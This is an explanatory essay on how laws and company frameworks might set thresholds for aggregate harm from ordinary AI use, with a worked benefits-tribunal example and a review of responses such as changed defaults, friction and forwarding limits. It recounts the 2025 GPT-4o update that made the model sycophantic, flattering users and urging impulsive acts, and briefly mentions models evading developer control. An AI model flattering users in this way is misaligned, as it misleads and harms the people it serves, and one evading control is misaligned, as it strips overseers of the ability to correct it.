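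A model's abilities also stay the same when more people use it. If its users double from 50 million to 100 million, the harm from a slight bias in its answers may double, but the model is no closer to a capability threshold. Google DeepMind considers the scale of a release, but only for models that have reached one of its capability thresholds. Under its framework, the company treats the risk from any model below those thresholds as acceptable, though it has other practices for less severe risks.

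Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. They say that focusing on dangerous capabilities leaves out slow, widespread effects such as large-scale discrimination or the decay of democratic norms. Their definition of intolerable risk includes unintended consequences from a chain of events, so it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. They offer a template for setting thresholds but leave it to others to decide where the red lines go.

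### Laws that require a single incident

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

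- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Suppose a flood of AI-written appeals delayed decisions on medical care, and 60 people died over a year as a result. That is more than 50 deaths, but they did not come from one incident. Even if a court treated the backlog as a single incident, helping someone write an appeal is not on the list.

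Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law concentrates on catastrophes rather than more immediate risks such as misinformation. The law's review process is unlikely to change this, because it does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three other definitions, which determine the models and developers that the law covers.

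New York's RAISE Act has the same limits, since the amended text from the New York State Senate uses the same figures and single-incident condition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, bringing the act closer to California's law and delaying enforcement until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

The condition has a practical advantage, since investigators can more easily trace one event to one model. But it excludes aggregate harm almost by definition.

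### How companies treat manipulation

Rules on manipulation come closer, because the harm can consist of many small changes in what people believe. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to society, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example. A company could therefore decide that flooding or a loss of variety in public debate was a systemic risk, but it would have to identify that risk itself.

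The code's idea of manipulation suggests a deliberate campaign. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a company might follow the code, describes "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It also lists the number of users as a factor to consider. It's unclear whether a chatbot with a slight, unintended political lean would count, since it might affect a large population without targeting it.

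Google DeepMind's exploratory capability level for manipulation covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. A model that shifted the beliefs of 100 million people by half a percentage point each could have a large total effect without substantially changing any one person's beliefs. To measure manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns people to no AI, an AI with explicit steering, or an AI without explicit steering, then compares their attitudes and behaviour. This measures the effect per person but not how many people are exposed.

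OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework for severe risks in 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead address it through its guidelines for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements. It includes harmful manipulation but sets no risk tiers for it, whereas cyberattacks have three. It describes influence operations, election interference and "other coordinated campaigns", but not uncoordinated use by ordinary people. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before release. This is even more true of aggregate harm, because it depends on how many people use the model and for what.

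Anthropic also has two frameworks. As of July 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Under its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53 and other laws, Anthropic assesses harmful manipulation. It says it also studies effects on society and elections, but it lists these outside the Responsible Scaling Policy's thresholds.

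### Thresholds based on the number of users

The Digital Services Act is one of two EU laws that take account of how many people use a service. It places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The news site CyberInsider reports that the company will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors and effects on users' physical and mental well-being. It must also undergo independent audits.

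These duties don't depend on anyone having misused ChatGPT, so an assessment could examine harm from ordinary use. But the threshold of 45 million measures users, not harm. A service with 44 million users would be below it even if it seriously harmed 1% of them.

The designation may also leave out much of what people do with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million people who use its search function are only some of its users. They describe the new duties as applying to that function, so it is uncertain how far these will cover someone who asks for help with a letter and never searches the web.

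Under the EU's AI Act, the number of registered users is one of several factors the Commission can consider when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. As in the Digital Services Act, a large number of users leads to closer supervision but not to a limit on harm.

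Some of these laws, codes and company frameworks require companies to look for harm across a population, but none sets an amount of such harm from ordinary AI use at which someone must act.

### Expected harm when nobody is attacking

Whoever wrote such a threshold would need a way to add up harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose one for deliberate misuse, so that outsiders can compare different companies' rules. For each type of attack they calculate:

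expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim €50,000. The expected loss is €500,000 a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 2%, the loss rises to €3 million, so AI has added €2.5 million.

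Anterola and colleagues apply the method to public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They estimate the added harm from cyberattacks at about $68 billion a year, with 73% of it from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. Most of these crimes cause losses far too small to meet SB 53's single-incident condition, although together the losses come to many times $1 billion. So even for deliberate attacks, a limit on single incidents could miss most of the harm. The researchers assumed the 73% share, chose many of their inputs by judgement, and fitted them to an estimate of global cybercrime that runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

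When there are no attackers, the formula becomes the one given earlier for small effects on many people, except that it counts only the risk that AI adds:

added harm = people exposed × added risk per person × severity

The added risk is the risk people face with AI minus the risk the same people would have faced without it. This difference already accounts for the baseline, so subtracting the baseline again would count it twice. Some of the people exposed may never use AI. These harms also have no equivalent of a successful attack, because they may be side effects of conversations that went well for the user.

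Restricting access also works differently when the harm comes from many ordinary users. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by a factor for how freely a company releases its model, set at 1 for public access through the company's own service. For cyberattacks, identity checks could greatly reduce this factor, because they are meant to exclude the few people who cause most of the harm. Ordinary users with no bad intent would pass those checks. If every user contributes equally to the harm, a company that wanted to halve it by restricting access would have to turn away half its users, who would also lose the model's benefits.

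### Rose's prevention paradox

Concentrating on the people at highest risk can miss most of the harm, as the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained in 1985. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. The risk rises steeply with the mother's age, but women under 30 had about half of the affected babies because they had most of the babies overall.

The same can happen with AI use. In a hypothetical example, 10 million people ask a chatbot for financial advice, and each has an added risk of 1 in 10,000 of falling into serious debt. Another 10,000 users are already in financial trouble and have an added risk of 1 in 100. The larger group has 1,000 additional cases and the smaller one 100.

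A company that identified everyone in the smaller group and protected them completely would prevent only 9% of the cases. Halving the risk in the larger group would prevent 500 cases, but each person's risk would fall by just 1 in 20,000, too little for anyone to notice. A measure that does a lot of good for a population may offer very little to each person in it, which Rose called the prevention paradox.

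Rose also warned that when each person gains so little, even a small risk from the preventive measure can outweigh the benefit. Small demands on users' time can outweigh it too. If a safeguard took each of the 10 million users one minute a year, it would take about 167,000 hours in total, or 333 hours for every case prevented. That may be worthwhile to keep someone out of serious debt, but clearly not to prevent a late library book.

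The smaller group still needs protection, because each of its members faces 100 times the risk. A threshold based only on the total would let a company neglect them as long as it slightly reduced the risk for everyone else.

### A worked threshold for a benefits tribunal

Imagine a tribunal that hears urgent appeals from people whose benefits have stopped. It used to receive 10,000 appeals a month, but now that chatbots help people write them, it receives 12,000, all sincere. These numbers are invented, but a real tribunal would face the same decisions.

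The tribunal first has to choose a harm specific enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened. It settles on an applicant waiting more than four weeks for an urgent decision, because "damage to the justice system" is too vague.

Choosing one harm also avoids having to compare different kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on a five-point severity scale. The top level could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. The researchers acknowledge that these may not be equivalent. The experts put false information among the five most severe risks, which is a reason to consider a threshold for it. However, their ratings are judgments, not measurements of how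 often harm occurs.

The tribunal's indicator is the number of long waits it records each month. A long wait only becomes visible after four weeks, so for earlier warning the tribunal also tracks how many appeals arrive.

The baseline is harder to establish. Last month 1,800 of the 12,000 applicants (15%) waited too long, compared with 400 a month before chatbots, but AI didn't cause the whole increase of 1,400. The tribunal has lost staff, and it estimates that long waits would have risen to 600 a month even without AI. About 2,000 of the applicants would never have appealed without AI. Some 300 of them waited too long, but a slow appeal doesn't leave them worse off than no appeal. Excluding them leaves 1,500 long waits among the 10,000 people who would have appealed anyway, which is 900 more than the 600 expected without AI.

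| People who would have appealed anyway | Long waits now | Long waits expected without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1,500 (15%) | 600 (6%) | 900 |
| The 600 who need an interpreter | 210 (35%) | 60 (10%) | 150 |

The second row is the reason for a subgroup floor, a minimum level of protection for every group large enough to measure. The tribunal decides that AI use must not raise any group's risk of a long wait by more than 20 percentage points. That risk rises by only 9 points for applicants as a whole, but by 25 for those who need an interpreter, perhaps because interpreters are scarce and longer appeals take up more of their time.

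#### Warning and action levels

The tribunal now has to decide how many added long waits are too many. It calculates that with overtime it could recover from up to 1,000 a month, but beyond that the backlog would keep growing. Its estimate of the added waits could be wrong by 400 in either direction. To be sure of acting in time, it would act at an estimate of 600, because the true number might already be 1,000. It could be sure that the limit had been passed only once the estimate reached 1,400.

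The choice of threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Raman and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and erring on the side of safety when data are limited. Anterola and colleagues also guard against false alarms. Their proposed threshold for cyberattack skills applies only when the lower end of the statistical range for a model's success rate is above zero, so that one lucky result doesn't trigger it. But by the method they name, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so the rule gives less protection than they intend.

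The tribunal can take both mistakes seriously by setting two levels. At 600 it issues a warning and takes only small, reversible steps, such as finding out which kinds of appeal have increased. At 1,000 it must act. The current estimate of 900 is between the two, but the tribunal must already act for people who need an interpreter, because their risk has risen by more than the 20-point limit. Since monthly totals vary, it might also require two months in a row above a level before it responds.

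#### Who decides

The tribunal has a reason to set the limits low, because fewer appeals would make its work easier, while AI companies have a reason to set them high. Applicants may value both a quick decision and help with their appeal. Raman and colleagues recommend that several kinds of stakeholders set thresholds by deliberating together. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, but AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. If only developers and governments set the threshold, the people who bear the harm have no say in how much of it is acceptable.

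Someone other than the company should also decide whether it has exceeded the threshold. Anterola and colleagues describe how Anthropic applied its threshold for models that significantly help experts make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that, on a literal reading, Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave such help. It added that this reading did not match the risks its policy was meant to address, judged that the model did not pass the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right that the wording was poor, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a badly written threshold or moving an inconvenient one. The tribunal's limits would be more credible if a regulator or parliament set them, published them before the results came in, and had an independent auditor check the figures.

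### Limits on totals, rates and added risk

A regulator could limit the number of people harmed, the share of users harmed, or the risk that AI adds, but each of these limits can lead to the wrong decision.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 1 million |
| Added risk per user each year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Added cases each year | 1,000 | 200 |

Only A would breach a limit of 500 cases per provider, although B is 20 times as dangerous for each user. If the limit forced A to close and its users moved to services like B, cases among them would rise from 1,000 to 20,000. A could also avoid the limit by splitting into several companies. SB 53 prevents a similar trick by counting a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates.

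A limit on the rate, such as 1 in 20,000, would have the opposite result. Only B would breach it, even though A accounts for 1,000 cases, five-sixths of the total. A could also halve its rate without preventing any cases if it attracted another 100 million people who only wanted recipes.

The average risk across a population can be low even when one group faces a high risk. For example, if 10 million users face an average added risk of 1 in 10,000, the risk could be 1 in 200 for 100,000 teenagers and about 1 in 20,000 for everyone else. The provider would comfortably meet a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average, even though the teenagers' risk would be 25 times that limit.

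Added risk is a better measure than a raw count because it leaves out harm that would have happened anyway. But the result depends on what the regulator compares AI use with. Google DeepMind defines its capability levels for misuse by comparison with a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether to release a model that has reached one of these levels, it may also consider what other companies already offer. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if their models are similar and have few safeguards.

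A company can reasonably measure its service's risk by how much harm closing the service would prevent, but this test fails when every company uses it. Suppose five equal providers together add 1,000 cases of harm a year, and the users of any one of them would switch to the other four if it closed. Each provider can truthfully say that closing its service would prevent no cases. A population-level threshold therefore has to compare the combined effect of all providers with what would happen if none of them offered the service.

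A combination of limits would avoid the worst of these errors. A public body could limit the total harm across all providers, require each provider to keep its rate of harm low, and set a minimum level of protection for vulnerable groups. If the total then exceeded its limit while every provider stayed within its own, the likely cause would be the number of users rather than a fault by any one provider.

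### Objections to such thresholds

Critics can fairly object that a harm threshold ignores benefits. In the tribunal example, AI helps 2,000 more people appeal each month. If 30% of them win, 600 people a month get money they were entitled to and would never otherwise have received. If the limit is set without considering this benefit, preventing those 600 appeals would count as an improvement.

The tribunal should consider the benefits when it chooses the limit and the response, but it should report the 600 and the 900 added long waits separately rather than as a net harm of 300. Someone who can't pay the rent while waiting for a decision gains nothing from a stranger's successful appeal. Subtraction makes more sense when the same people gain and lose. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their $68 billion total leaves out AI's help in defending against cyberattacks. If better defences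 offset 75% of the added harm from the most common crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion, and the people protected would largely be the same ones the attackers threaten.

Uncertainty about causes is a harder problem. The estimate of 900 depends on the tribunal's guess that there would have been 600 long waits without AI. If staff cuts alone would have caused 1,000, AI has added only 500, which is below the warning level. One solution is to base the warning on all long waits, whatever their cause, because applicants need a quicker decision either way. The tribunal would then need evidence about AI's role only before restricting AI use. The Digital Services Act takes a partly similar approach, since a service with enough users must assess its risks before anyone has shown that it caused harm.

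People may also change the number without reducing the harm. Once long waits have consequences, the tribunal could send back lengthy appeals as incomplete and restart the four weeks when they are resubmitted. An AI company that had to keep a certain kind of conversation below a limit could make its detector less sensitive. Anterola and colleagues note that outsiders find it hard to verify companies' existing thresholds because these often rely on private tests. Their proposal fixes the test, the number of trials and the computing budget in advance, since models succeed more often with more computing power. The tribunal could similarly fix the date from which it measures each wait, and publish how many appeals it sends back.

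No provider sees the total across all providers, and companies that set their own thresholds may respond differently to similar risks. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattack skills, which led it to add safeguards to GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview did better on this test but triggered nothing under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no such threshold. Anthropic separately gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work.

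The tribunal can count every appeal itself, but no single organization records every effect on people's opinions or mental health. To apply a limit to these effects, a public body would have to combine several companies' figures with surveys of the whole population. The Digital Services Act alone doesn't produce this combined measurement, because each designated service assesses only its own risks.

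## Choosing a response when no user is at fault

A tribunal that exceeds its limit on long waits must act, but it has no good reason to punish people who filed sincere appeals. Philosophers disagree about whether people who each contribute a little to a large harm have done anything wrong, and the answer affects which responses are fair.

### Responsibility for a harm that nobody causes alone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom turns up the current on a different victim's machine until the victim is in agony. In another version, each torturer turns a dial that slightly raises the current on all thousand machines. No victim can feel the difference that one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause just as much pain. As the writer Julian Sanchez explains, Parfit concluded that the second group acts no less wrongly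 than the first, because considering each act's effects in isolation isn't enough.

Some philosophers reply that an act can be wrong only because of the difference it makes. If turning one dial adds no suffering, then no single torturer has acted wrongly, however terrible the combined result. But if none of the thousand turns added any suffering, together they couldn't cause agony. At least some of them must make things worse, even if the victim can't tell which.

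Most AI users differ from the torturers, who know what they are doing together and have no good reason to do it. Someone who uses a chatbot to appeal against a benefits decision doesn't know how many others are appealing, and may need the money for rent. So even a reader who agrees with Parfit has little reason to blame that person. A resident who knows that the planning office can't cope and sends a tenth letter repeating the first nine has less of an excuse.

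Large organisations raise a related difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the results. Thompson argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that punishing individuals can be unfair to those who could not have prevented the outcome, while blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. The philosophers Braham and van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome that several people produce together but none of them is responsible for.

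Thompson thinks people in organisations escape blame too easily. He rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because everyone involved could use it and then nobody would be responsible. AI companies could make the same excuse if users would switch to a competitor. But Thompson accepts that some disasters are far larger than anything individuals can fairly answer for. He proposes giving named people the job of monitoring how an organisation works and making or recommending changes before it causes harm. If they neglect that job, it is clear whom to blame.

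An AI company or a court could appoint such people, but nobody could do so for ten thousand residents who have never met. Thompson's solution therefore applies only to the organisations involved.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory of responsibility does apply to the crowd. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops, where shoppers, retailers and subcontractors all take part in a system that harms workers. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, distinguishes liability, which assigns blame for past harm, from the responsibility people have because they take part in an unjust process. This forward-looking responsibility requires people to work together to change the process, but doesn't imply that they are guilty of anything. Young kept liability for those who had done wrong, such as a factory manager who has workers beaten.

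In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr objects that taking part in such a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. If so, a government might have a duty to help an overloaded court even if it did nothing to cause the surge. In *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, Guljar (2026) defends Young but says a dilemma remains, because blame doesn't fit harms without an identifiable wrongdoer, yet it seems intolerable that nobody should answer for them. Thompson's proposal partly resolves this, because someone would answer for failing to fix the process.

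These theories matter in practice because a company that bans a user should be able to tell them what they did wrong, but it can change its product even if no user is at fault. For example, it can make its chatbot draft shorter letters without accusing anyone who sent a long one. The change still affects innocent people, so it should inconvenience them only slightly, and the company should have some evidence that it reduces the harm.

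### Six kinds of response

Of the responses that affect users directly, changing a model's defaults usually burdens them least and limiting volume burdens them most. Regulating organisers and strengthening institutions place little burden on ordinary users but often require new laws or public money.

| Response | Who can do it | Cost to benign users | How to tell whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
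| Change the model's default behaviour | AI company | Some get answers they like less | Compare people or towns that randomly got the old or new default |
| Inform users | AI company, platform or institution | A little reading time | Check whether people act differently |
| Add friction | AI company, platform or institution | Time and effort, which some can spare less than others | Check whether harmful acts fall more than useful ones |
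| Limit volume | AI company, platform or institution | Some lawful uses become impossible | Check whether the total falls and whether people evade the limit |
| Regulate organisers | Lawmakers, regulators, platforms or AI companies | Little, unless the rules also cover informal groups | Count campaigns that still hide their organiser |
| Strengthen the institution | Government or the institution | Little, apart from higher taxes | Measure waiting times and the quality of decisions |

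### Changing the model's default behaviour

OpenAI made a change of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company fixed the problem without having to decide whether any user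 had misused the model.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

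OpenAI's safety tests also missed the problem. The tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no pre-release test specifically tracked sycophancy. The release process had much the same gap as a usage policy that addresses only bad intent. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user ratings are good.

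The case shows that a company can change its product for hundreds of millions of people within days. OpenAI did not publish a measurement of users' wellbeing before and after the change, so we don't know how much harm it prevented. The problem was also unusually easy to fix, because the company had caused it a few days earlier and still had the previous version. When AI-written appeals overload a court, the model may be working well, with no faulty update to withdraw.

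A company could still reduce such harms by changing a chatbot's defaults. To preserve variety, the chatbot could ask residents what they have noticed about a junction before it suggests any arguments. To reduce the reading load, it could draft one page unless the user asked for more. If an office receives 1,000 letters a month and shorter drafts cut the reading time for each from 40 minutes to 25, staff would save 250 hours a month without anyone having to give up their letter. Users should be able to override the default, since someone with a complicated case may need a longer draft.

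Changing a default can also be more intrusive than it looks, because people can ignore a notice but may never realise that a default has changed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not proactively announced the GPT-4o update and said it would announce even subtle changes in future.

### Informing users and asking them to pause

Giving users information leaves the decision to them, but it often has little effect. For example, *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment in which nudging people who followed sources of misinformation did not change whom they followed.

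Warnings can also shift work from companies to users. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, make this criticism of ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes. A warning that a tribunal is overloaded could also discourage someone with a strong case from appealing. Information is more promising when acting on it helps both the user and everyone else. For example, a chatbot could tell claimants that a short letter with the right documents is easier for an official to handle.

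Friction goes further by making people do something before they can continue. In 2020 Twitter tested a prompt that asked people to open an article before they retweeted it. People opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and some decided not to retweet, according to Digital Trends' *Twitter’s experiment to get you to read stories actually worked*. These were Twitter's own figures, and people can open an article without understanding it. But such a prompt might help with stories like the one about the doctor who died after vaccination, where the article was more cautious than its headline.

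*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested three kinds of nudge on people who had said they would share a piece of disinformation. After a nudge meant to distract them, 66% still chose to share it, compared with 70% after a nudge to take another perspective and 78% after an existing type of nudge. Some people may have changed their answer only because the researchers asked twice, so the nudges may account for only part of the drop in sharing.

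Even a modest effect can become large if each share leads to others. Suppose a prompt cuts sharing by 22% at every step. By the fifth step, there would be only 29% as many shares as without it (0.78⁵). Appeals to a tribunal don't multiply like this, because one person's appeal doesn't usually cause another's. A prompt that deterred 22% of claimants would cut appeals by 22%, and some of the people it deterred would have had good cases.

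Friction can also affect groups differently even when everyone faces the same prompt. On 20 October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button to encourage people to add a comment. In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) studied more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and found that the change significantly reduced sharing, and did so significantly more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones. A company that adds friction to political uses should therefore measure the effect on each side.

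### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

Since 2018, WhatsApp has limited how many chats any user can forward a message to at once. It encrypts messages so that it can't read them, so it can't limit only the false ones. It announced the limits as a test in July 2018, after rumours about child abductions had led to lynchings in India. Fortune (2019) reported that people in India could forward a message to five chats at once and people elsewhere to 20. In January 2019 WhatsApp extended the limit of five to everyone, according to an update to its *More changes to forwarding* (2018). In April 2020 it added a limit of one chat at a time for messages that people had already forwarded many times.

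WhatsApp acknowledged that much forwarding is harmless or useful, citing jokes, prayers and helpful information. It reported that the earlier limits had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. Within weeks of the one-chat limit, the company announced a 70% drop in highly forwarded messages (The Next Web, 2020). These are large effects for such a small inconvenience, but the figures don't separate useful messages from harmful ones, and both may have fallen equally.

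Before the one-chat limit, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, used a model from epidemiology to simulate how content would spread through public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. In the model, people who see a message may "catch" it and pass it on. A limit of five chats slowed the spread by up to a hundred times compared with an earlier limit of 256, but highly viral content still reached the whole network.

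Delaying a message can reduce total harm if people lose interest before it reaches them. About 80% of the images in the researchers' data circulated for no more than two days. A delay also gives fact-checkers time to respond, although it would help less with a rumour that people keep sharing for months.

Later evidence shows that the limits were easy to evade. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. WhatsApp had labelled some media as forwarded many times, but 59% of the copies of that media did not carry the label. One way to evade the limits is to save a video and upload it as a new message. A campaign organiser has more reason to do this than someone passing on a joke, so the limits may restrain benign users more reliably than organisers.

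Harmful messages also continued to spread widely while the limits were in force. In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) analysed more than 5 million messages that users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh had donated from nearly 6,000 groups. They estimated that misinformation, hate speech and propaganda reached nearly twice as many people as other messages that had been forwarded many times. Harmful messages reached about five times as many people as normal messages, but that comparison is less fair because a fact-checker had looked for harmful content only among messages forwarded many times. The study has no data from before the limits, so it can't show how much further the messages would have spread without them.

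A limit like WhatsApp's would work for AI only when a few users produce much of the total. To limit letters from thousands of people who each write once, an AI company would have to stop helping after a fixed number of letters, and anyone who asked after that would be refused, however strong their case.

### Organisers and institutions

Regulating organisers, for example through the disclosure duty discussed earlier, puts the burden on the people who decide what a campaign does, but it would do nothing about a surge that nobody organised.

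Strengthening the overloaded institution, for example with more staff or simpler forms, best respects people's right to use it. But at a tribunal, shorter waits may encourage more people to appeal. The tribunal should therefore judge success by how long people wait and how good its decisions are, and shouldn't treat a rise in appeals as a failure.

### Who should act

The best argument for making AI companies act is that they alone can change their models' defaults, and they see patterns of use that nobody else can. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in days, far faster than a legislature could have passed a law. Maitra and colleagues add that it is unreasonable to expect users to show restraint when companies design their products to encourage use. They cite climate change research suggesting that attention to individual responsibility can crowd out collective action. They want governments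 as well as companies to take responsibility, including through product recalls and stronger laws.

Opponents can reply that the same power is a reason for companies to hold back. A company that can take a weekend to change the answers hundreds of millions of people receive can influence public opinion by mistake or to suit itself. Nobody elected it to decide which political arguments people should hear or how many appeals a court should receive. When a parliament limits access to courts, it has to do so publicly, and people can challenge the law. If a company quietly makes its chatbot less helpful, users may not know.

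Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) support this side in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* with the principle that people entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an AI agent acting for them. The paper is about websites that block such agents, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot that helps with an appeal. Pattison and colleagues also argue that AI could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers and advisers. A company that rationed this help would take it away from people who can't afford the alternative.

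That argument is strong for each person considered alone, but it doesn't settle what should happen when everyone uses the same right at once. Pattison and colleagues allow restrictions that address concrete harms by the least restrictive means. For an overloaded court, that would usually mean trying simpler forms and extra staff before limiting anyone's access.

Companies can't fully meet the demand not to steer opinion, because a chatbot has to answer in some way and every default has some influence. A company that learns its model leans towards one side and leaves it that way has also made a choice. Companies should therefore correct faults in their models' answers, such as flattery, invented court rulings or giving everyone the same three arguments. Public bodies should decide whether to restrict lawful requests, because that means weighing one person's access against another's.

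Neither AI companies nor regulators can do their part well alone. Thompson says that whoever oversees an organisation needs both knowledge and independence, and that these can conflict. An AI company has the knowledge but has a financial interest in the result, while a regulator is more independent but lacks the data. Companies could share totals from this data with the regulator, which could then check whether their changes work. For defaults on contested political questions, companies also need outside views. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to include broader, democratic feedback, but it did not say how much weight this would have.

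### Matching the response to the mechanism

Once a harm has passed the limit that triggers action, four questions can help to choose a response. More than one may apply.

1. **Would most of the harm end if one person or organiser stopped?** If so, deal with that person or organiser. A heavy user may need only a limit on volume, while a campaign app may need a duty to disclose who runs it.
2. **Does the harm come from the model's answers?** If many small effects add up because the answers flatter people or make them think alike, the AI company should change the default and test the change on a random group first.
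3. **Does each act lead to more acts of the same kind?** If people keep reposting a rumour, or chatbots keep citing one another's mistakes, slow the spread or correct the source. Even a small reduction at each step can have a large effect on the total.
4. **Are there more lawful requests than an institution can handle?** If so, increase its capacity and make requests easier to process. Fees and caps should come last because they turn away people with valid claims.

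Whoever chooses the response should decide beforehand what would count as success, check how the response affects vulnerable groups, and set a date to end it if it hasn't worked.

In the earlier example, the tribunal had to act because applicants who needed an interpreter were much more likely to face a long wait. The appeals were all sincere, nobody had organised them, and one did not cause another. The tribunal should therefore start by paying for more interpreters. It could also ask AI companies to make their chatbots draft shorter appeals, which would leave less to translate. Charging a fee might shorten the queue too, but it could do so by deterring the applicants the tribunal was trying to protect.
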